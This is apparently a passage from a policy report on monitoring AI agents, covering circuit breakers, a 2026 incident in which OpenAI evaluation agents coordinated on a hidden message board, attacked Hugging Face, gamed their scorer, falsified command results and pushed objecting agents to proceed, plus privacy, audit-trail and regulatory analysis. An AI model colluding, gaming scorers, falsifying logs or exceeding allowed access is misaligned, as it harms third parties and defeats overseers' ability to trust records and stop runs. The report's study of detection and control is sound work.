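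Participants may also react to the threshold itself. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached the second threshold and closed on two of the rule's first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Investors had probably rushed to sell before trading stopped, which made a stop more likely. AI agents that know a threshold could do the same, and a dishonest seller could set off a breaker on purpose to interrupt its rivals. Keeping the exact threshold secret reduces these risks but makes it harder for honest participants to plan.

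### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a cascade among agents run by one company, OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI also owned the computers and kept detailed records, so it was much better placed to monitor the agents than a marketplace or regulator would be.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Two staff members from METR, which tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

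Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together to fool the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack gained them nothing, because the scoring program didn't run the check they were trying to get around.

The dates below come mainly from a technical report by OpenAI.

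| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an earlier message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | Staff traced it to the evaluation and the message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity made a shared service unavailable | Security staff took the service offline, repaired it and let evaluations resume |
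| July 8 | Agents started a new message board | No response from OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access and disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
| July 19–21 | A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, linked its agents to the intrusion and announced this publicly |

METR found that more than 50 agents joined the new board within a few hours of the first message. If that took four hours, the number doubled about every 43 minutes. Participation took days to pass 1,200, partly because OpenAI started more batches of agents on July 10 and 11. At the early rate, it would have passed 1,200 about three hours after reaching 50. That early growth was much too fast for a daily review of the logs.

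Most of the signs described earlier were present. Of 533 agents already active on the board when it began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

Messages also weakened some agents' objections. OpenAI describes an agent that had decided not to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Some others refused to take part, so the board didn't affect every agent the same way.

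In September 2026, outside researchers reported a separate message board on a wiki.

### Recording, noticing, understanding and stopping

OpenAI had recorded much of the agents' activity before anyone understood it. Staff saw the message board in late May and again after the alert of June 27, two weeks before the attack. The main failure came later, in working out what the activity meant and deciding whether to stop it.

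In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) attributes this partly to how OpenAI divided the work. A researcher reading one agent's transcript could see odd behaviour, a security team could see suspicious network traffic, and an engineer could see a failing service. Each had a reasonable response to their own part of the problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or how important the agents' communication was. They repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed.

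Singh compares that decision with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which repeated decisions to proceed made technical problems seem acceptable. The comparison is useful, although the public record contains little about why the staff on duty on June 27 thought the run could continue. Singh recommends that a safety team review findings from both researchers and security staff before any restart, and have the power to refuse it. Such a review would have addressed the July decision more directly than another detector.

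Understanding a large incident also takes a lot of work. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Its researchers used about $400,000 worth of AI computing, which OpenAI provided free, and their AI assistants produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One assistant left out a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. An operator trying to understand a growing cascade would have much less time to check such work. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents can overload human oversight before anyone can intervene.

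Stopping can also be incomplete. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on July 19 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work using the research model's family. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version. In the laboratory case, the head of the lab stopped the main agent after 12 minutes by telling it to stop. An oversight agent removed the most visible unauthorised software 18 hours later but missed the other 107 components. Cuadros and Maiga report that a detailed audit found them days later.

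If recording, noticing, understanding and stopping each succeeded 90% of the time, and failures were unrelated, the whole process would succeed 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Perfect recording would raise this to only 73%.

### When agents alter the records

The logs from the incident were also not fully reliable. METR found that at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of those it examined, contained some command results that agents had deliberately falsified, so the record didn't match what the agents had done. The falsifications it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seemed to want to deceive the automatic scorer, not human investigators.

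METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its search missed several cases that the researchers found in other ways. A skilful falsification would also be harder to find than a test. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that the logging system worked correctly but stored false results that agents had fed into it.

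Agents also made the records incomplete. Some used other channels, and resets of their working environment erased parts of their transcripts. METR estimates it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It checked its coverage by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had sent each one. An operator could routinely run the same test by comparing an agent's own log with records from the services that received its messages. This would catch an agent that alters only its own log, but not one that controls both sets of records.

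By July 19 some agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages but can't rule it out. Hourly copies on a separate system would have limited this risk.

### What the incident can show about released agents

These agents were under internal evaluation, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that it uses in its products. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In a later test, OpenAI found that agents using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task. We therefore can't use the incident to estimate how often released agents would organise an attack.

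The OpenAI case is better evidence about monitoring. OpenAI had the authority to stop every agent and access to most of the records, and it still missed several chances to act. Anyone monitoring agents from several companies might have neither that authority nor that access. OpenAI might also have caught the problem if it had monitored the reasoning traces of the agents in this evaluation, as it already did for many coding agents.

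The incident also complicates the choice between testing and monitoring. OpenAI was testing the agents individually, and they formed a group by accident. Even tests of separate agents need monitoring for contact between them, and testers who let powerful agents interact need a reliable way to stop them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now monitors reasoning traces whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. Other programs look for signs of trouble in the models' internal activity and pass them to an automated investigator, which can alert staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it covers. A company whose agents do cheap, routine work might not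 be willing to pay for that much extra computing.

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This may be the most important change, because the June 27 run continued when staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff must stop a run after a serious alert unless they can show that it is safe to continue. The company is also working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert.

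OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out the stop. It tracks the models running on the company's research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if Control Room fails, so agents can't escape control by disabling it, but a fault could interrupt harmless work across the company.

If every step takes as long as the rules allow, about an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and the halt. The last 35 seconds are 1% of that time. Activity that doubles every two hours would grow by a factor of 1.4 in that hour, compared with 64 in 12 hours. Activity that doubles every 43 minutes, as estimated for the new message board, would grow by a factor of about 2.7 in that hour.

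These times are targets, and OpenAI has not yet published how often it meets them. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect a different one. The June 27 alert also came two weeks before the attack and didn't prevent it.

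OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for the most advanced models. This could keep a company from resuming a run just because it has repaired one service, provided that someone has the power to reject the documentation.

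Control Room works because one company owns the computers. OpenAI can't use it to halt another company's agents, and no developer can remotely halt a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. If a false instruction is spreading among agents from three companies, each company needs a way to stop its own agents and a person who can contact the other two. If two companies stop their agents within an hour and the third takes 12 hours, the third company's agents can spread the instruction to the others again if those restart before the 12 hours are up.

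## What monitoring costs in privacy and confidentiality

A monitor that collects more detail can detect more, but an agent's log also contains information about the person or company the agent works for. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users.

### One day in an assistant's log

Suppose a woman uses an agent as a personal assistant. Part of its log for one day might look like this:

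| Time | Record | What a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| 07:40 | Books a taxi from her home to a fertility clinic | Her address and a medical matter |
| 08:05 | Tells her employer's scheduling agent that she has a dental appointment | She is hiding the visit from her employer |
| 12:30 | Asks a letting agency's agent for one-bedroom flats, up to £1,400 a month | She may be leaving her husband, and the most she will pay |
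| 13:10 | Renews her membership of a political party | Her politics |
| 22:45 | Asks her bank's agent to delay a loan payment | She is short of money |

None of these entries proves much alone, since she might be visiting the clinic for a job interview. But the agent's reasoning trace could remove the doubt, for instance if the agent noted there that her husband mustn't find out about the flat. The log would then contain information about him too, although he never agreed to use the agent.

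The clinic, the bank and the letting agency would each know only one of these facts if there were no agent. The agent's deployer can see them all, which is why Chan and colleagues think agents' activities may be easier to monitor than people's.

Most monitoring needs only a small part of such a log. For example, a monitor checking whether letting agencies are colluding needs the rents they quoted and the dates. But an investigator may need everything the assistant read that day to find where it picked up a hidden instruction.

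### Trade secrets and control of the data

Companies have secrets in their logs as well. A log might show that a kettle seller pays £20 for each kettle and would accept as little as £23. A rival that obtained the log would know how far to undercut the seller, and a buyer would know when to stop negotiating.

Pooling the records gives power to whoever holds them, even if nothing leaks. A marketplace that also sells its own goods could study its retailers' logs to decide which of their products to copy. A government could search the records for everyone who had joined a particular political party. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting collection according to how risky the agent's work is. They also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the records.

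### How shared price data can help sellers collude

Sellers who keep prices high need to notice when a rival cheats. Suppose the two kettle shops each earn £1,100 a day at £30, and one could earn an extra £500 a day by offering secret discounts. When the other finds out, it will start a two-week price war that cuts the first shop's profit to £300 a day, a loss of £11,200. If discovery takes 30 days, the discounts bring in £15,000 and are worth offering. But if a data pool shows each shop the other's sales the next morning, the discounts bring in only £500, so neither shop offers them.

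Something similar seems to have happened in Denmark, where the competition authority began publishing individual firms' prices for ready-mixed concrete in 1993 to encourage competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices rose 15% to 20% within a year, and they could not explain the rise by higher costs or a building boom.

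An average can reveal a rival's price when there are few sellers. A shop that charges £30 and sees a two-shop average of £29 knows its rival charges £28. US antitrust agencies once treated exchanges of price data as generally safe if an outsider ran them, the data was more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. They withdrew that guidance in 2023.

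A simpler protection is to send current prices to the monitor and not to the sellers. This doesn't weaken detection, because a regulator can screen prices without showing anyone the results. It doesn't help where shops must display their prices, but it keeps discounts and negotiated deals private.

### Checking without storing, and deleting early

A deployer can check an agent's actions as they happen without keeping a log. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging app that deletes harmful messages automatically but doesn't save conversations. Such a check can stop a payment above the user's limit or a message containing a password. It can also keep running totals, such as the number of agents that have switched energy supplier in the past hour, without recording which ones.

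Real-time checks catch only problems that software can recognise immediately. A kettle price of £30 breaks no rule on the day a shop sets it. It looks suspicious only when compared with months of earlier prices, so someone must have kept a record of them.

Keeping logs for a short time is a compromise. Three days may be enough to investigate a cascade that doubles every hour. But the Hugging Face break-in began two weeks after the June security alert, so a three-day limit would have erased the early evidence. Chan and colleagues add that logs may need to outlast the agent, because some harms appear only after it has stopped running.

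Operators could keep different records for different lengths of time. A marketplace might keep prices for years, messages for a month and reasoning traces for a few days, and suspend deletion for the agents involved whenever an alarm goes off. This would preserve the evidence for most price screens while deleting the most personal material first. It would still lose the messages behind any collusion that took longer than a month to notice.

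### Summaries, coded names and access on request

Chan and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail: totals, individual records without identities, and records that identify people. Totals protect users' privacy best but rarely show what caused an alarm.

Removing names from records protects people less than it seems to. Suppose a pool of records covers a million users, and someone knows a woman's street and the week she visited a clinic. If one user in 10,000 lives on that street, 100 users match. If one in 200 of those visited the clinic that week, she is probably the only match left. Free text makes this worse because an address or a child's name can appear anywhere in a message.

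How removing owners' names affects detection depends on what replaces them. If each owner has a permanent code, a monitor can still discover that one company runs ten selling agents, but it can also build up a history of each person. If the codes change every day, the monitor can't build up that history, but it also can't link Monday's sales to Tuesday's.

Restricting access leaves the records intact but limits who can read them. Investigators might have to use approved searches, or request particular records and give a compelling reason. If an investigation concerns a specific user, Chan and colleagues suggest that an independent adjudicator could approve the release of identifying details. Restricted access works well after an alarm or a complaint, but badly for discovering an unknown ring, since an investigator doesn't know which records to request. A monitor therefore needs some data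 that it can search freely, such as prices with owners' names replaced by codes, and a separate procedure for obtaining the rest.

### Calculating a total without seeing the parts

Companies can also calculate a joint result without showing anyone their own figures. Suppose three deployers want to know how many of their agents switched energy supplier in total. Their figures are 400, 380 and 420. Each splits its figure into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two servers.

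| Deployer | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,250 | −850 | 400 |
| B | −300 | 680 | 380 |
| C | 90 | 330 | 420 |
| Total | 1,040 | 160 | 1,200 |

Each server publishes only its total, and the two totals add up to 1,200. Neither server can work out a deployer's figure unless the two share what they received. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which each half alone reveals nothing. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a single computer add up encrypted figures without decrypting them.

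The surge is as easy to detect as it would be with open records, because the total is exact. But the companies have to agree in advance what to calculate, so an investigator can't browse the data for something unexpected. A deployer could also submit a false figure, and the secrecy would make the lie harder to find. The method is therefore better for detecting fraud against banks than collusion among the companies supplying the data.

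### Differential privacy

An exact total can still expose someone. If the count is 1,200 including the woman's agent, anyone who knows about the other 1,199 can work out what her agent did. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to a figure before its release. Chan and colleagues suggest using it for summary statistics about agents.

The strength of the protection depends on a parameter called ε (epsilon). Including one agent's record can multiply or divide the probability of any possible result by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so one agent's record changes the probability by at most about 10.5%. A reader of the published count therefore learns very little about whether it includes any particular agent.

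If each agent can add at most one to the count, a standard method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The noise is symmetric around zero, with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε = 0.1. The table compares this noise with what a ring of five colluding agents and a herd of 5,000 agents acting together would each add to the count.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Ring of 5, in standard deviations | Herd of 5,000, in standard deviations |
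|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 141 | 0.04 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.35 | 354 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 3,536 |

At ε = 0.1, the herd is obvious, but the noise hides the ring of five colluding sellers. A better analysis of the same count wouldn't help, because the privacy guarantee limits how much any five agents, colluding or not, can change the probability of any result. Together they can change it by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. An alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate can therefore detect the ring at most 1.65% of the time.

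Publishing the count repeatedly makes the ring easier to find but weakens everyone's privacy. If the marketplace releases a new count each day for 100 days, the noise in the average falls to about 1.4, and a ring that is active every day may stand out. But the daily values of ε add up to 10 for an agent that appears every day, and because e^10 is about 22,000, that agent has almost no protection.

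The operator can instead divide a fixed allowance among the releases. To publish 24 hourly counts with a total ε of 0.1, it would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 340 to each count. A herd of 5,000 would still be about 15 standard deviations above normal, so the operator can reliably detect large surges from hourly counts even with differential privacy.

The calculation also assumes that each person has one agent. Someone with 50 agents in the count has an effective ε of 5, which allows a factor of about 148. To protect people instead of agents, the operator must limit how much each owner can add to the count, which requires knowing who owns which agents.

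Somebody has to hold the true count before adding the noise. If users don't trust anyone with it, each agent can add noise to its own report instead. With 10,000 agents, the combined noise would have a standard deviation of about 1,414, so the herd would be only 3.5 standard deviations above normal.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The closest precedent for a pooled record of agents' trades is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders in US shares and options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed it in May 2010, the month of the Flash Crash, and adopted the rule requiring it in 2012. The exchanges reported that it was fully working in July 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how the database joins records that brokers and exchanges used to keep separately.

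The system follows an order through what the SEC calls a daisy chain. Each broker or exchange that handles the order reports it under an identifier, and the central database links the identifiers and gives the whole chain one number. Companies report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade, and regulators receive corrected, linked records by 8 a.m. on the sixth day. Regulators can use these records to investigate manipulation, but they get them much too late to stop a crash.

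Linking orders to customers takes two more steps:

1. The broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into an interim code and sends only the code to an isolated database.
2. That database converts the interim code into a customer code, which regulators can use to follow one customer's trades.

Someone who trades through three brokers should have the same customer code at all three, so a regulator can add up the trades without knowing the person's name. The SEC acknowledges a gap for foreign customers, who may use different government documents with different brokers and so receive several codes. A marketplace could use the same approach to find out that ten selling agents have one owner.

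#### Costs and lawsuits

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. According to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2026), the operators had cut that to about $188 million by November 2025, including $122 million for cloud computing. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, nearly three times the 2016 estimate.

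The main reason is volume. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database received 154 trillion events in 2024. Cloud fees that year were $135 million, or less than a dollar per million events. Records of agents' trades might also be expensive to store in total even if each one costs very little, and conversations would take up more space than orders.

The database has also been the subject of lawsuits for years. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on who should pay for it. The SEC approved a new funding arrangement in March 2026, and opponents challenged it within days.

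A separate lawsuit by investors challenges the data collection itself. Their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance call the database the largest government-mandated collection of personal financial data in American history (*NCLA to Federal Court*, 2026). They argue that it violates investors' constitutional rights and that Congress never authorised it. The court paused the case until July 15, 2026, and a week after that date the lawyers asked it to stop the delays. Since March 2026 the database's operators have been allowed to delete anything more than three years old, although the lawyers' statement says regulators can access the data "forever".

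#### The retreat on personal data

The original plan would have put customers' social security numbers, birth dates, names and addresses in the database. The SEC dropped the social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers in 2020, before customer reporting was complete. In February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual Americans. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and provided for the deletion of details already collected. According to the order in the Federal Register, the changes would save $7 million to $9 million a year.

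The securities industry had pressed for this. SIFMA, a trade group for banks and brokers, had warned for a decade that the database would be a target for cybercriminals. The industry also had a financial interest in a smaller system, but that doesn't reduce the security risk.

Regulators who need a name now ask the broker for it, as the law firm Katten's *SEC Grants Further Relief from Including Personally Identifiable Information* explains. Brokers have ten business days to answer through the older request system. This keeps names out of the central database, but one commenter told the SEC that a single response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. A system that releases personal data on request must protect the responses as carefully as the database.

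Removing names also doesn't settle who may use the remaining data. The rules forbid exchanges from using other companies' records commercially, and require access controls and logs of who has viewed which records. In April 2026 the SEC still asked the public how to stop an official from using the database to monitor someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

The worry about insiders is reasonable. The SEC's inspector general found that a former employee had accessed and shared confidential information about investigations without permission, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026). *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that an industry group cited leaked case files as proof of the continuing risk to personal data. The leak concerned investigation files, so it is stronger evidence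 of how staff handle sensitive information than of how secure the audit trail is.

#### The proposal of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) explains that the agency would repeal the 2012 rule, and brokers and exchanges would report much the same information directly to the SEC or a company it chose. Congress, instead of the industry, would pay for the system. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and the SEC has set no date for a final decision.

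This could settle the dispute over funding and make one organisation accountable for the costs. But it would give the government control of the whole database, which is unlikely to satisfy investors who object to the government collecting records of their trades at all.

The audit trail's history supports pooling coded records and holding the names elsewhere. After regulators gave up the names, they could still follow one customer across several brokers. Names would be harder to separate from AI agents' logs, because a conversation can identify someone in any sentence, while a share order has only a few fixed fields. A pool limited to prices, quantities, times and coded owners would avoid most of that difficulty, but it couldn't be used to find collusion in messages.

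### Data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about any identifiable person. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent card may name the user, and that a log may count as personal data if, for example, the agent can open files about people. The woman's log would certainly count, and the GDPR protects its entries on her health and politics more strictly than most other personal data.

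The GDPR allows a company to monitor on the basis of a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, if people's own interests don't outweigh it. The company must state its purpose, collect no more data than that purpose requires and delete the data when it is no longer needed. Keeping every conversation in case a future investigator wants it would be hard to justify under these rules, while keeping only hourly totals would be much easier.

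Coded records can still be personal data, because the company with the key can identify the people in them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same records might not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling may help a monitor that receives prices and coded owners from a marketplace but never receives the key. It helps less with conversations, which may identify people without a key.

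People can also ask a company to delete their data in some circumstances. That seems to conflict with tamper-evident logs, where a deletion breaks the sequence of codes. The company can instead encrypt each user's personal text with a separate key and calculate the codes from the encrypted version. Destroying a user's key then makes that user's text unreadable but leaves the sequence intact.

### No-logging terms for business customers

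Contracts can limit monitoring more than the law does. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that model providers were promising business customers increasingly strong confidentiality. Some providers agreed not to log a model's inputs or outputs, though they still checked them for abuse in real time. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Other terms barred training on customers' data or let customers have logs deleted after a set time. One service let customers turn off its safety filters, which could leave the provider with neither a record nor a real-time check.

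These terms date from 2024, and providers may have changed them since. The conflict remains, because a company negotiating a £50 million contract has good reasons not to let its model provider keep the conversation. So the most valuable transactions may leave the fewest records with outsiders, in which case a study based on providers' logs would under-represent them.

A provider's promise not to keep logs doesn't stop a customer company from keeping its own. A regulator or marketplace could require the company to keep a log and ask for it only after an alarm, so the company's secrets would stay on its own computers until then. But a colluding company would control the evidence against it, so the marketplace would still need its own record of prices and orders.

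### Invented users in simulations

Multi-agent testing can avoid most of these privacy problems. *Magentic Marketplace* used invented customers and businesses, so the researchers could store every message and publish the results without exposing anyone. A tester can give a simulated user a clinic appointment, a loan and a secret plan to move, then check whether the user's agent reveals any of them to a letting agency. Running the same test on real users would require reading their private information.

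The privacy advantage of testing before release shrinks as the simulation becomes more realistic. If a developer builds the invented customers from real logs, a rare combination of details may still identify a real person. Joint tests between companies also put trade secrets at risk, even when every customer is fictional, because the selling agents are real.

Simulations can also reduce how much data monitors need to collect from real users. Before release, a marketplace could run its sellers' agents with invented shoppers and record everything, then test how well a monitor detects collusion using only prices and times. If adding the messages raised the detection rate only from 80% to 82%, the marketplace would have a good reason not to collect real customers' messages, while a rise from 20% to 80% would be evidence that the intrusion was worth considering.

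## Deciding whether monitoring can stand in for testing

Because harms develop at such different speeds, a developer or regulator needs to compare testing with monitoring separately for each one.

### A model for one harm

The comparison below uses a simple model made for this report, not a published result. Suppose a group of agents has a fault that would do total harm *H* if nobody stopped it.

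- *s* is the chance that testing before release finds the fault and the developer fixes it.
- *q* is the chance that monitoring finds the fault after release and somebody stops it.
- *f* is the share of *H* that has already happened by the time they stop it.

With testing alone, the fault does no harm if the test finds it and full harm if the test misses it. The average harm is (1 − *s*)*H*. With monitoring alone, the fault does harm *fH* if the monitor finds it and *H* if not, so the average is

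*qfH* + (1 − *q*)*H* = [1 − *q*(1 − *f*)]*H*

Leaving costs aside, monitoring alone beats testing alone when this is smaller than (1 − *s*)*H*, which simplifies to

*q*(1 − *f*) > *s*

The left side is the share of the harm that monitoring prevents on average, and the right side is the share that testing prevents. The inputs in the table are illustrative.

| | Slow price rise | Fast cascade |
|---|---|---|
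| Testing finds and fixes the fault (*s*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Monitoring finds it (*q*) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Harm done before it stops (*f*) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Share of harm that monitoring prevents, *q*(1 − *f*) | 0.48 | 0.09 |

Monitoring works better than testing for the price rise and worse for the cascade, even though the monitor is more likely to detect the cascade. Monitoring would do better than the test for the cascade only if the operator stopped the cascade before two thirds of the harm was done, since *f* must be below 1 − *s*/*q*.

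Developers can estimate *s* by planting known faults in a simulated group. If testers find six of 20, *s* is about 0.3 for faults of that kind, though real faults may be harder to find. Operators can test a monitor the same way, and can estimate *f* by timing the response. Estimates of *q* must account for the power to act on what monitoring finds. If a regulator can legally stop only a third of the price rises it finds, *q* drops from 0.6 to 0.2. Monitoring then prevents only 16% of the harm, and testing becomes the better choice.

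### Whether to drop the test

A developer that already plans to monitor needs to know how much more harm a test would prevent. If testing and monitoring find faults independently, this amount is *s*[1 − *q*(1 − *f*)]*H*, which is 0.156*H* for the price rise and 0.273*H* for the cascade.

Suppose each fault has a one in five chance of existing and would do £2 million of harm. Testing for the price rise is then worth £62,400, and testing for the cascade is worth £109,200. A developer should pay £80,000 for a group test that covers the cascade, but not for one that covers only the price rise. If one simulation can cover both, it is worth the sum, £171,600.

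By the same method, adding monitoring to a test is worth £134,400 for the price rise and £25,200 for the cascade. Monitoring also has drawbacks to weigh against these amounts, including false alarms, lost privacy, and the cost of staff and storage.

The test and the monitor may not find faults independently. The test is worth £24,000 if it finds only price faults that the monitor would also have found, and £120,000 if it finds only those the monitor would have missed. A developer thinking of dropping a test for price rises should therefore check which faults each method misses. The overlap hardly matters for the cascade, because the monitor prevents little of the harm even when it finds the fault.

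### Lasting damage and who pays for it

A marketplace that knows who bought the kettles can refund them. If it refunds three quarters of what they overpaid before it stopped the price rise, *f* falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and monitoring prevents 57% of the harm. No similar remedy can restore a deleted archive or remove a medical secret from the memories of every agent that has read it. The operator can reduce this kind of harm only by responding faster or by releasing fewer agents at first.

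Average costs can also obscure how bad the worst outcome would be. A 1% chance of losing £100 million has the same average cost as a certain loss of £1 million, but only the first could bankrupt the deployer and leave it unable to compensate its victims. When the worst plausible outcome is that bad, a developer should run the test even if it costs more than it saves on average.

The calculation changes again if the developer doesn't bear all the harm. The test for the cascade saves £109,200 on average, but if the developer would suffer only a tenth of the harm, the test saves it just £10,920. The developer would then refuse to spend £80,000 on the test, even though the total saving is larger than that. The law could require the test or make the developer pay for the harm.

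### Rules before the event and liability after it

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when companies understand the risks of their work better than a regulator does. It is also cheaper to administer, since courts act only when someone has been harmed. Regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't afford to pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell recommended generally using both, in a mix that depends on these four conditions.

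Deployers usually know more than regulators about their own agents, which favours liability. They have less of an advantage when a group of agents causes the harm. Neither kettle seller, for example, can see the other's instructions. Both arguments for regulation apply strongly here. A shopper who has overpaid by £8 won't hire a lawyer, and may be unable to prove whose agent raised the price. A start-up with £1 million in assets could set off a £10 million cascade but lose at most £1 million.

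Monitoring does not fully belong to either side of Shavell's comparison, because it can stop harm while it is happening. It can also make liability more effective, since victims with access to joined logs have a better chance of proving who harmed them. A government that relied on liability instead of required tests would therefore still need to require good records.

### What drug regulators learned

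Drug makers have tried selling products first and watching for harm afterwards. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 without adequate studies of its effects in pregnancy. Doctors eventually linked it to severe limb defects, and the manufacturer withdrew it there in 1961. By then it had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, partly because the defects became visible only at birth, months after the mothers took the drug. In the United States, where Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug without better evidence, the official count was 17.

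Medicines still need monitoring after they have been tested in trials. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) later left the market or received an FDA safety communication or the agency's strongest kind of warning. For half of those 71, the first such event came more than four years after approval.

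Monitoring can miss harms that also have common, innocent causes. The painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks, but these are so common that a doctor could easily blame a patient's age or diet. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a randomised trial, begun when the drug was already on sale, clearly showed the increase. People monitoring AI agents may also need to run an experiment after release, such as shuffling some shoppers' search results, to tell collusion from innocent price rises.

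Monitoring also depends on someone acting on what it finds. Stein and colleagues report that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. They note that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. They warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless companies have good reasons to do it well.

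The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug trial can recruit people much like the future patients, and one patient's reaction rarely depends on what other patients take, whereas a shopping agent's results depend heavily on the other agents in the market. Antibiotics are a closer match because widespread use breeds resistant bacteria. A trial can show that an antibiotic cures an infection, but doctors have to keep testing bacteria from patients to learn when it stops working. The need for continued testing supports monitoring agents for effects that appear only at scale, but no regulator would accept it as a reason to skip the trial.

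### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that sells kettles probably wouldn't.

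The EU AI Act requires both testing and monitoring for high-risk systems. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 9*, an official copy of the article, says the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) may test at any stage of development but must test before release. The Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". Article 9 does not mention interaction with other AI systems, and its tests concern whether the system works consistently for its intended purpose.

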